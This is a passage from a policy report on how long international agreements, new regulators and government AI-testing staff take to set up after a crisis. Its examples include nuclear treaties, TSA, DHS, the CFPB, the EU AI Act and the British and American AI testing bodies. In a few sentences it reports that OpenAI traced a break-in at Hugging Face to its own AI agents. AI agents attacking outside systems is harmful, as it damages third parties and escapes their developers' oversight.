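| Chernobyl, April 1986 | notification and assistance conventions, September 1986 | 5 months |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety, June 1994 | 8 years 2 months |
| Covid-19, January 2020 | WHO Pandemic Agreement, May 2025 | 5 years 4 months |
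| Fukushima, March 2011 | non-binding action plan | – |

The Cuban missile crisis is the best evidence for the optimistic view. It frightened both leaders, and without it Khrushchev might not have accepted a limited test ban in 1963. But that ban had been proposed by the summer of 1962, before the crisis. The hotline also followed an earlier idea, as the United States had suggested better emergency communications in a disarmament proposal in April 1962. Castle Bravo appears in the same table because the test ban had two warnings. Counting only from Cuba makes the treaty look about ten times faster than counting from Castle Bravo, which started the campaign for it.

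Crises between rivals can also stop or delay negotiations. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the Paris summit that might have advanced the test ban collapsed. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed the Senate's vote on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the start of strategic arms talks. In November 1983, during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, Soviet negotiators walked out of the INF talks, and they did not return to arms talks until March 1985. An AI disaster that looked like an attack by one country on another could have the same effect.

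The Option Space compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and Covid-19, and found that warnings more often led to agreements when five conditions were already in place:

- an institution that could bring countries together and draft a text
- clear evidence of the cause
- harm that crossed borders
- political incentives that pointed the same way
- a technical or policy solution ready to use

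Three Mile Island harmed nobody abroad and exposed failures that the United States could fix by itself. The response to Covid-19 had an existing institution to work through, the World Health Organization (WHO), but the United States and China were arguing about where the virus came from. The eventual agreement has no enforcement power, and the United States is not part of it.

The essay calls its list a rough map rather than a predictive model, and four well-known cases cannot show which condition matters most. The ozone case fits one of the conditions badly. When countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, scientists had not yet established that industrial chemicals caused the hole over Antarctica, and the strongest evidence came out two weeks later. But negotiators already had a framework convention, signed two months before the hole became public, and chemical companies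 expected to profit from substitutes. Preparation and aligned interests may make up for some missing proof.

AI currently meets few of these conditions. It meets one because an AI incident can cross borders in seconds. But no international body has both technical expertise on AI and the trust of the United States and China, which see AI as a contest. Attributing the Hugging Face break-in took nine days, even with OpenAI examining its own agents. Attribution could take much longer if the suspect were a foreign government.

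Leaving out rival powers can speed up a treaty. The Option Space notes that the Mine Ban Treaty took 14 months with fast-track diplomacy. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on AI training without the United States and China would leave out most of the companies it was meant to limit.

### Agreements without a treaty

Rival states can avoid the delay of ratification if they settle for something less than a treaty. The hotline agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union took effect the day they signed it, 20 June 1963, because it did not need the Senate's approval. The line was working by 30 August. Some treaties let governments apply the terms provisionally while ratification continues.

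The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons around the start of the Geneva talks in 1958, without a written agreement or international inspections. The pause lasted nearly three years. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later, so it must have begun preparing before the announcement. The United States resumed within weeks.

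A three-year pause in AI training would give governments and researchers time for many of the slower measures. But the nuclear pause was easier to maintain, because each side could detect the other's large tests from far away and no private company lost money while it waited. AI training could not be detected that way, and companies would lose money during a pause.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

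The first binding international treaty on AI took roughly the median time to negotiate. An expert committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, began studying the idea in 2019, and formal talks began in 2022. The European Union and 11 non-member countries, including the United States, also took part, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The Council adopted the text in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September, about two and a half years after the talks began.

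Ratification has been slow. The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The European Parliament approved joining by 455 votes to 101, which still left the final decision to EU governments (Sud.ua, *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*). The EU ratified in May 2026, 20 months after the signing ceremony (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Countries are still signing the treaty, including Armenia in January 2026 (Report, 2026, *Armenia signs CoE's AI convention*).

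No disaster prompted the convention, and the expert work began three years before ChatGPT. So governments can negotiate about AI without a warning, at least on a subject where they already agree. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It excludes national defence and most research on unreleased systems, and countries may exempt national security work. It has no international inspectors, and China did not take part. A company could do a dangerous training run in a country that had ratified the convention without breaching it.

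### The US–China dialogue

Any limit on the largest training runs would need the United States and China to take part. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, a precedent cited in Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither the meeting nor the agreement set up a process that could lead to a treaty.

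The current talks between the United States and China grew out of trade diplomacy. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington on 25 September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI.

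The announcement came 67 days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The hotline, the first agreement after the Cuban Missile Crisis, took about eight months, but that agreement specified the cables, the teleprinters and the route. The September statements do not define an incident or name the officials who would use the channel. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, noted both omissions in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

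On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the US-China AI channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. In the Caixin opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that they also discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

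Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's account was vaguer. According to Centrum.cz, it mentioned preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The Taiwanese outlet UDN gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*), but public reports don't make clear whether that round took place.

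Competition over chips continues alongside the talks. The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. On 3 December Qiu Wenxing, a senior diplomat at China's embassy in Washington, criticised the US for increasingly treating trade as a security question. Congress was then trying to attach several China bills to the annual defence package, including one on location tracking for exported chips, according to Zaobao's *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触*. If China first encounters location checks as a measure against it, American negotiators may find it harder to propose them later as a safeguard for both sides.

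At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, rejected calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow development, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, preferred safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. The experts still favoured working with the United States on safety. An agreement to report incidents therefore looks much closer than an agreement to pause.

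By the four clocks, the United States and China are still in preparatory talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times. Even if formal negotiations began in January 2027, a treaty would enter into force in October 2028 at the pace of New START, or in late 2031 at the median pace. New START's pace is optimistic, since its negotiators had an earlier treaty to copy and inspectors who already knew the work.

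Before even the incident channel can work, each government must require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, because it cannot pass on a warning it never received, the consultant Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and each would need technical staff to handle the messages. The disclosure process that the Super Intelligence Force began designing in October could become the American part of this system, but so far the federal rules on reporting incidents are voluntary.

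## Building a regulator: agencies assembled after a crisis

As long as federal rules on reporting AI incidents are voluntary, a company can keep an incident quiet without breaking them. To make reporting compulsory, Congress would have to pass a law and then find an agency whose staff can read the reports, inspect the companies and penalise those that hide something. Governments have built several agencies quickly after disasters, and auditors have written a good deal about how that went.

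### From statute to first enforcement

Much of a regulator's lead time is still ahead when the president signs the law. The usual steps are:

1. The legislature creates an agency or gives an existing one new powers.
2. The president or a minister appoints a leader. In the United States the Senate usually has to confirm the choice.
3. The agency receives a budget.
4. Managers hire staff or borrow them from elsewhere in government.
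5. Lawyers and specialists write detailed rules. US agencies normally have to publish a draft, collect public comments and respond to them.
6. Inspectors visit companies for the first time.
7. The agency brings its first enforcement case, and companies find out what breaking the rules costs.

Some of these steps can overlap; for example, officials on loan can draft rules while the Senate debates a nominee. The last three are harder to overlap, because inspectors need rules to check against, and companies need time to comply before anyone can fairly punish them. Legislators can shorten the wait by writing the duties into the law itself, or by giving the new agency rules that are already in force. They can also set a deadline, as Congress did for airport security in 2001.

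### A year to hire 56,000 screeners

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, private companies screened passengers at American airports. On 19 November 2001, 69 days after the attacks, President Bush signed a law that created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). It gave the agency one year to put federal employees at passenger checkpoints nationwide, and until 31 December 2002 to do the same for baggage screening. TSA met both deadlines. By the end of 2002 it had hired 56,267 screeners for about 433 airports.

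The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began with 12 employees. The Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which TSA later joined, investigated the hiring drive afterwards. DHS OIG's *Review of the Transportation Security Administration's Management Controls* (2005) describes an agency that relied on executives on loan from companies and other parts of government. Working groups handled the law's separate requirements, and TSA took seven months to set up a team to manage the whole programme.

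TSA hired a testing company, NCS Pearson, to recruit and assess the screeners. TSA did not yet know how many it needed, so it told bidders to assume between 28,000 and 50,000 or more. Pearson offered to hire 30,000 for $104 million, working from its existing offices and expecting to assess about 35,000 applicants. Within a month of signing, TSA decided to hold assessments within two hours' drive of each applicant's local airport, and told Pearson to open about 150 temporary centres. Pearson did not get the schedule of airports until 14 June, almost halfway through the contract. Far more applicants failed than expected, and Pearson assessed about 328,000 people for a final bill of $741 million.

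Most of the extra money seems to have paid for a volume of work that nobody had estimated before signing. Extravagance probably explains only a small part of the overrun, although newspapers focused on a centre at a resort in Telluride, Colorado, which cost about $40,000 for each person hired. Pearson's original price works out at about $3,000 per applicant assessed, and the final bill at about $2,300. The comparison is rough, because many applicants failed the computer tests and never reached the medical ones, and a bigger operation should cost less per head. With a few more months, TSA could have settled how many screeners it wanted and run a trial to see how many applicants would pass.

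TSA's haste also left it with too few people to supervise the spending. When it signed the contract, its only contracting officer was also responsible for many other expensive contracts. Defence Department auditors later found that $298 million of Pearson's costs lacked adequate documentation. Soon after TSA met its deadlines, reports emerged that the background checks on its new screeners were incomplete, and DHS OIG opened a separate review of those checks.

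TSA's later record is a reason not to blame all its problems on the first year. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. On that evidence, the checkpoints were unreliable even though TSA had had more than twelve years since meeting its deadline to retrain its staff and replace its equipment. Roth (2016), the inspector general's testimony to the Senate, noted that TSA had accepted most of his office's audit recommendations.

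TSA also repeated its contracting mistakes under much less pressure. In 2016 it awarded the consulting firm Accenture a recruitment contract worth up to $290 million. DHS OIG's *TSA Needs to Improve Its Oversight for Human Capital Contracts* (2021) found that TSA had not managed the contract in a fiscally responsible way, HSToday reported.

### Merging 22 agencies

Bush at first opposed creating a department for homeland security, but on 6 June 2002 he announced a plan for one, and twelve days later he sent Congress a draft bill. A national commission had recommended a smaller merger of agencies in early 2001, before the attacks. Bush signed the Homeland Security Act on 25 November 2002, and most of the department's agencies transferred to it 96 days later, on 1 March 2003. DHS combined 22 agencies with about 170,000 employees, including the Coast Guard, the Secret Service, the customs and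 immigration services, TSA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

David Walker, head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had warned senators in June 2002 to expect trouble and to balance the urge to "do it quickly" with an equal need to "do it right". Walker (2002), in *Homeland Security*, gave the example of the Defense Department, which Congress had formed by merger in 1947. Its parts already had similar missions, yet Congress had to amend its structure in 1949, 1953, 1958 and 1986. The department still accounted for 6 of the 22 areas on GAO's high-risk list, which covers the federal operations most exposed to waste and mismanagement.

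GAO added DHS to that list in January 2003, before most of the agencies had moved. GAO's *Major Management Challenges and Program Risks* (2003) gives three reasons: the merger was huge and complex, the agencies brought existing problems with them, and failure could have very serious consequences for the country. GAO estimated that large organisations generally take five to seven years to transform successfully, even when there is less pressure for quick results.

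DHS took longer. In 2013, ten years after the listing, GAO narrowed the entry from the whole transformation to the department's management. Government Executive (2013) reported that DHS had fully or mostly completed only eight of the 31 improvements GAO wanted. In 2021, GAO found that DHS met three of the five criteria for leaving the list. In 2023, GAO narrowed the entry again, to information technology and financial management.

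Those two functions were still on the list in July 2026, alongside a newer entry on federal disaster assistance. *Department of Homeland Security* (Currie, 2025) explains that GAO added disaster assistance in February 2025, partly because more than 30 federal bodies share responsibility for disaster recovery and survivors struggle to navigate them. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reports that DHS has yet to carry out 507 recommendations, 39 of them priorities.

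Parts of a merger can take a long time to finish. In May 2026, DHS was still modernising the accounting systems at the Coast Guard, FEMA and the immigration enforcement agency, and GAO judged two of the project schedules unreliable in *Financial Management Systems* (2026).

DHS can be on the list without being a failure, or even worse than average at fixing its faults. It had acted on 86% of GAO's recommendations within about five years, compared with 77% across the government.

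### FEMA and Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005, two and a half years after DHS opened, and killed more than a thousand people. FEMA, once an independent agency that reported directly to the president, was by then part of a department that existed mainly to stop terrorists.

*A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the House committee report on the response to Hurricane Katrina, describes the damage to FEMA. When the storm hit, the agency had about 500 vacancies out of roughly 2,500 positions, and eight of its ten regional directors were acting. Its national response team had once consisted of about 125 hand-picked people who trained together. After 2002, funding for the response teams dried up and they stopped exercising, until they were little more than names on a roster. FEMA's senior disaster officials warned their director about this in a June 2004 memorandum,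 and the committee found no sign that anyone had acted on it.

DHS had also separated preparing for disasters from responding to them. The law required FEMA to write the national response plan, but the department gave the job to TSA, which hired a contractor. Most grants to states and cities moved to an office with a background in law enforcement. The homeland security director of New Orleans asked to spend grant money on cheap flat-bottomed boats so that police and firefighters could rescue people from floods. Officials refused because the grants were mainly for preparing for attacks with weapons of mass destruction. DHS officials responded to such complaints by saying that cities could buy equipment for natural disasters if it would also help after an attack, and GAO's auditors partly agreed.

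Michael Brown, FEMA's director, also blamed budget cuts, though DHS and White House budget officials disputed that the budget had been cut. Some of the missing money had moved to other parts of DHS along with the functions it funded, and some had paid for setting up the department.

The Senate inquiry's report, *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006), also found that FEMA's relationships with state and local officials had suffered when the grants moved. But it blamed Brown's leadership as well, along with flaws in the levees, a city plan that promised help with evacuation without arranging any, and a Louisiana transport department that had done nothing to prepare for its role.

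The Senate inquiry also praised the Coast Guard, whose rescuers saved more than 33,000 people. The Coast Guard had moved into DHS on the same day as FEMA. Unlike FEMA, it kept its missions together, because the 2002 law required DHS to leave the Coast Guard's functions and capabilities intact, and its commandant reported directly to the secretary.

### How much to blame on haste

A government building an AI regulator after a warning should expect troubles like DHS's if haste caused them, but if the size of the merger was the cause, it could avoid most of them by not merging existing agencies. No experiment separates the two causes, but comparing DHS with other agencies helps.

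The Defense Department was also created by a giant merger. Congress debated that merger for longer, but the department has still had management problems for decades. TSA was built quickly and without a merger, and its early faults were a wasteful contract, thin supervision and incomplete checks on new staff. Those faults are expensive, but an agency can correct most of them within a few years. DHS's longest-lasting problems, with its computers and accounts, look much more like the Defense Department's than like TSA's first-year problems.

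Haste probably affected what went into the department. A witness from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the administration was proposing a solution before congressional investigators had established what went wrong before 11 September. Early signs pointed to poor coordination among intelligence agencies, yet the plan left out the CIA and the FBI. Haste may not fully explain the choice, however. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006) argue in *Crisis Bureaucracy* that presidents also use reorganisations to gain more control over agencies, including over work that has little to do with the reorganisation's stated purpose.

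Haste does not easily explain the decisions that weakened FEMA most. In 2002 Congress split up the agency's preparedness work, although the president had proposed keeping it together. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, moved more of it out of FEMA in 2003, despite Brown's written objection. By then the department was already open, and nobody had set a deadline.

The size of the DHS merger explains most of the lasting faults, and haste explains some of the early waste and perhaps some of the design. That is fairly good news for AI policy, since an AI regulator would be far smaller than DHS. Building one quickly by merging existing teams would still be risky, though. GAO observed in 2003 that productivity and effectiveness usually fall in the first stage of a large merger, because managers concentrate on combining the organisations and employees worry about their place in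 the new one. If a government reorganised its few AI experts straight after a warning, their work could suffer just when it was most needed.

### Two better starts

Perrow (2006) points out in *The Disaster after 9/11* that the United States had few institutions suited to an attack on that scale when it happened. Two other bodies, also formed after crises, had much more to build on.

The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979. By December the companies that ran America's nuclear power plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to evaluate each other's plants, and its teams began work in 1980. The companies paid for it themselves, so they did not have to wait for Congress.

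INPO could start this quickly because the US Navy had been running nuclear reactors since the 1950s and had trained thousands of people to a strict standard. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the first nuclear submarine, and many of its staff were also Navy veterans. The companies also shared a strong motive, because another serious accident anywhere could have ended the whole industry. A government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), already existed and had the power to close a plant.

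INPO needed the NRC's power to close plants. It criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s, which suggests that the system as a whole worked, although the NRC had tightened its own rules over the same period. Neither body noticed that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before workers found it during repairs in 2002.

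Like INPO, the White House accord of September 2026 has companies arrange their own checks. But its signatories have no equivalent of the Navy to recruit inspectors from, and no AI regulator has standing power to stop a training run if a company ignores its auditor.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took longer to create and had more legal power from the beginning. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, proposed such an agency in 2007, before the worst of the financial crisis. President Obama's administration took up the idea in June 2009, and he signed the law that created the bureau on 21 July 2010. It opened exactly a year later. It brought its first enforcement case on 18 July 2012, ordering Capital One to refund about $140 million to two million customers whom call-centre staff had pressured or misled into buying extras with their credit cards.

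The CFPB inherited much of what other new agencies have to build. Congress gave it 18 existing consumer laws to enforce, along with most of the rules other agencies had written under them. Staff who knew those rules moved over from several of those agencies. The Federal Reserve funded it, so it didn't have to ask Congress for a budget each year. The law also allowed a year for preparation, during which Warren led the team that set up the agency.

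The slowest step in building the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) was getting a director. Republican senators refused to confirm anyone unless Congress weakened the bureau. Without a director, it could examine large banks from its opening day, but not payday lenders or most other lenders that were not banks. Obama appointed Richard Cordray during a Senate recess in January 2012, and the Senate did not confirm him until July 2013. Money and engineers cannot speed up a step like that. A regulator can also stop working after it is built. In February 2025 the CFPB's acting director, whom President Trump had appointed, told its staff to stop nearly all their work.

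| Body | Crisis to founding | Founding to start of work | What it had in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSA | 2 months | 12 months until federal screeners were in place | 12 employees and some borrowed executives |
| DHS | 14 months | 3 months | 22 working agencies and an outline of a smaller merger |
| INPO | 8 months | within about a year | Navy-trained staff, industry money, the NRC |
| CFPB | 22 months | 12 months, and 24 to the first enforcement case | existing laws and rules, experienced staff, secure funding |

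In the table, the CFPB's crisis starts with the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008. DHS has the shortest time from founding to opening, but only because its agencies already existed. GAO still considered the department's transformation unfinished ten years later.

### How long AI rules have taken

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest AI law in force. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021 without a disaster to respond to. The Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and for general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. The table shows the number of months since the proposal.

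| Step | Date | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
| Parliament and governments agree on a text | 9 December 2023 | 32 |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| First bans on uses of AI apply | 2 February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models begin | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
| Duties for most high-risk systems (originally August 2026) | 2 December 2027 | 79 |
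| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products (originally August 2027) | 2 August 2028 | 87 |

The rules most relevant to severe risk moved faster than the table suggests. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and legislators worked out most of that chapter after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Commission got enforcement powers over such models 44 months after ChatGPT appeared. This would have taken longer if the Act had not already been under negotiation, much as the drug law that followed thalidomide would have taken longer without Senator Kefauver's bill.

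The high-risk duties were postponed because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, and many governments were slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules. The law postponing the duties came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them would have applied. Companies that had prepared on time gained little from doing so, and companies may take later deadlines less seriously once a regulator has missed its own.

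American states have been quicker, partly because they have asked for less. California's SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and took effect in January 2026, but its history goes back to at least 2024, when Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill and then asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The state attorney general enforces it, so California did not have to create a new regulator.

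New York's RAISE Act began as a bill in March 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, 22 months later. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the bill much closer to California's law. In return, New York gets a dedicated office to oversee AI developers, which California lacks. The state is placing the office inside its Department of Financial Services, which already licenses and examines banks and insurers, so it starts with a legal department, a budget process and colleagues who know how to run an examination.

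Illinois's law relies on audits, so it depends on having enough competent auditors. Financial audits work because accountants have shared standards and a licensing system that took decades to develop. AI auditors have little of either so far. If there are too few competent auditors by the state's deadline, companies will get weak audits or the state will postpone the deadline, as Europe did.

A federal AI regulator would probably need about two years from the signing of a law to its first enforcement case. The CFPB took 24 months, and the EU's general-purpose rules also allowed 24 months between entry into force and the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. Both had unusually good foundations. If Congress passed a law in the middle of 2027, companies might not face a first case until the middle of 2029. Officials could shorten the wait considerably by drafting the rules in advance,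 or by giving the powers to an agency that already inspects companies. TSA completed a much larger hiring task in a year, but only by spending seven times what it had planned.

An AI regulator would also find it hard to copy TSA's speed, because TSA's recruits needed little training. The 2001 law required 40 hours in a classroom and 60 hours on the job before a screener could work alone. It takes years to train someone to judge whether a frontier model is safe. The US government's CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute already employ people who can test advanced models, although neither can fine a company or stop a release. A regulator that hired from them could start sooner, but they would then have to replace the staff they lost.

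## Hiring and training government AI experts

A testing body that lost an expert to a new regulator would need three months to more than two years to replace them, depending mostly on how much the new hire already knew. US agencies publish average times for most of the steps. The NRC's decades of experience training nuclear inspectors give a good idea of how long the training can take.

### From vacancy to useful work

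Before an agency can advertise a job, it needs money for the salary and permission to hire. Nobody publishes an average time for this step, which can take days or years. For example, President Trump froze most civilian hiring from January to October 2025. Agencies must now send annual staffing plans to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), according to FEDmanager's *Federal Hiring Push, Contractor Cuts, Faster Retirements*.

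OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026) puts the average federal time to hire at 101 days in the 2024 fiscal year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) divides this into 55 days from the request to hire until a candidate accepts, and 46 more until the first day at work. The average was four days shorter in 2021, according to FEDmanager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*. OPM wants to bring the average down to 80 days. GAO, the government's auditor, took about 103 days to fill its own critical jobs in 2024, according to its inspector general (GAO OIG).

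Agencies could hire AI experts faster with powers they already have. Since December 2023, the Office of Personnel Management has let them fill many AI jobs without rating and ranking applicants. But 26% of hiring managers did not know about the hiring flexibilities they had, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Nine in ten open competitions also relied entirely on résumé reviews and applicants' ratings of their own skills, which are a poor way to find out whether someone can test a frontier model.

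Some AI testers also need a Top Secret clearance. To judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which of its answers are right, and the government keeps that knowledge secret. Vetting for high-risk posts, which include those with Top Secret clearances, took an average of 148 days in early 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Czyz's *Personnel Vetting* (2026) reports that Top Secret clearances took 206 days a year earlier. The council, which oversees vetting across the government, is aiming for 75 days.

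Both averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with clearances, reports that contractors wait 243 days on average when all cases are included. More than half of that time passes after investigators finish, while officials decide the case. GAO has warned that the official data on clearance times are not reliable enough for proper oversight.

About 80% of people start work before their full clearance, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies supplied data. They start after a preliminary determination, which is based on a quick check of forms, fingerprints and the most useful records. For high-risk posts the check takes about 24 days, so it fits into the 46 days between accepting a job and starting it. The most highly classified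 work usually still has to wait for the full clearance.

Training takes the longest. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives new reactor inspectors 24 months to qualify (*Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors*, 2025). The basic level takes several months (NRC, 2023), after which trainees may do small parts of an inspection under close supervision. They then learn a speciality, such as fire protection or cybersecurity, and must convince a board that they can work alone.

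Suppose an agency with the money and permission to hire asks to fill a post on 4 January 2027. The table assumes average hiring times, a clearance process that starts when the candidate accepts the offer, and the full training period that the NRC allows.

| Step | Time | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate accepts the job | 55 days from the request | 28 February 2027 |
| Expert starts work | 46 days from acceptance | 15 April 2027 |
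| Top Secret clearance | 148 days from acceptance | 26 July 2027 |
| Basic training | several months from the first day | about autumn 2027 |
| Full qualification | up to 24 months from the first day | April 2029 |

The process takes about 27 months, most of it spent on training. Meeting OPM's 80-day hiring target would save only three weeks. Hiring people who need less training would save much more. The NRC accepts earlier experience in place of parts of its training programme, and many of its inspectors come from the Navy or the nuclear industry. A researcher from a frontier AI company would already understand the models, but would still have to learn how to question a company's staff and collect evidence that holds up in an enforcement case. That might take months rather than two years, but no AI regulator has trained enough inspectors for anyone to know.

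### The pay gap

The experts who need the least training are also the most expensive to hire. The top of the ordinary US federal pay scale in 2026 is $197,200 a year. An agency can apply to pay more for a critical position, generally up to $253,100, but the law allows no more than 800 such positions across the government.

Britain's AI Security Institute pays its researchers a technical allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered between £65,000 and £145,000 (roughly $190,000). At the top of that range, the allowance made up more than half of the pay.

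In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. That is more than seven times the top of the federal pay scale, and it excludes salary. The average covers all employees, so leading researchers probably receive much more.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that testing experts are especially hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Some experts join the government anyway, including Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at the US testing body, who used to lead research on aligning models at OpenAI. But a government could not match company pay for a large team. Paying 184 people $1.5 million each would cost $276 million a year, more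 than three times the budget that one think tank has proposed for the whole US testing body. Governments therefore have to recruit people who care about the work itself, and there may not be many of them.

### How Britain built its institute

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the British government announced a £100 million taskforce on AI models. When its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, started in June, the responsible department employed one full-time frontier AI researcher. In November the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

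| Date | Technical staff |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 |
| February 2024 | more than 20 |
| May 2024 | more than 30 |
| 2025 | more than 100 |

AISI published its first test results on AI models in May 2024, 13 months after the government announced the taskforce. Several things made this possible. The money was available before the staff arrived, and Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The technical allowance helped with pay. Hogarth's team also signed contracts with outside groups, including the one now called METR, so work could begin before its own researchers were in place. Sunak was also hosting an international AI summit in November 2023, which set a deadline.

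Britain also had a good supply of AI experts to hire, since Google DeepMind is based in London. Geoffrey Irving, who became AISI's chief scientist, had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. A government without a leading AI company nearby would probably have needed longer to hire such experts.

Thirteen months is probably close to the shortest realistic lead time for a testing body that starts with almost nothing. AISI did not need a new law, because it tests models with companies' cooperation and has no power to compel them. It was also one of the first government teams to recruit AI specialists. After a serious warning, several governments and every large AI company might try to hire the same few hundred specialists at once. More money would then mostly raise their pay, at least until new people finished training.

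AISI has since become influential without formal powers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none found by its American counterpart.

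### America's testing body

The Biden administration announced an American AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same week Britain launched its own. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the Commerce Department.

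CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. By either estimate, the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, spends far less than Britain on testing their models.

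CAISI also lost two directors in 2026. In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead it, and the White House had him removed after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, became acting director, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

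In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Two sources told Transformer that testing continued, so the government may still be learning from it, but outside researchers can no longer check the results or build on them. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear politics could influence CAISI's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

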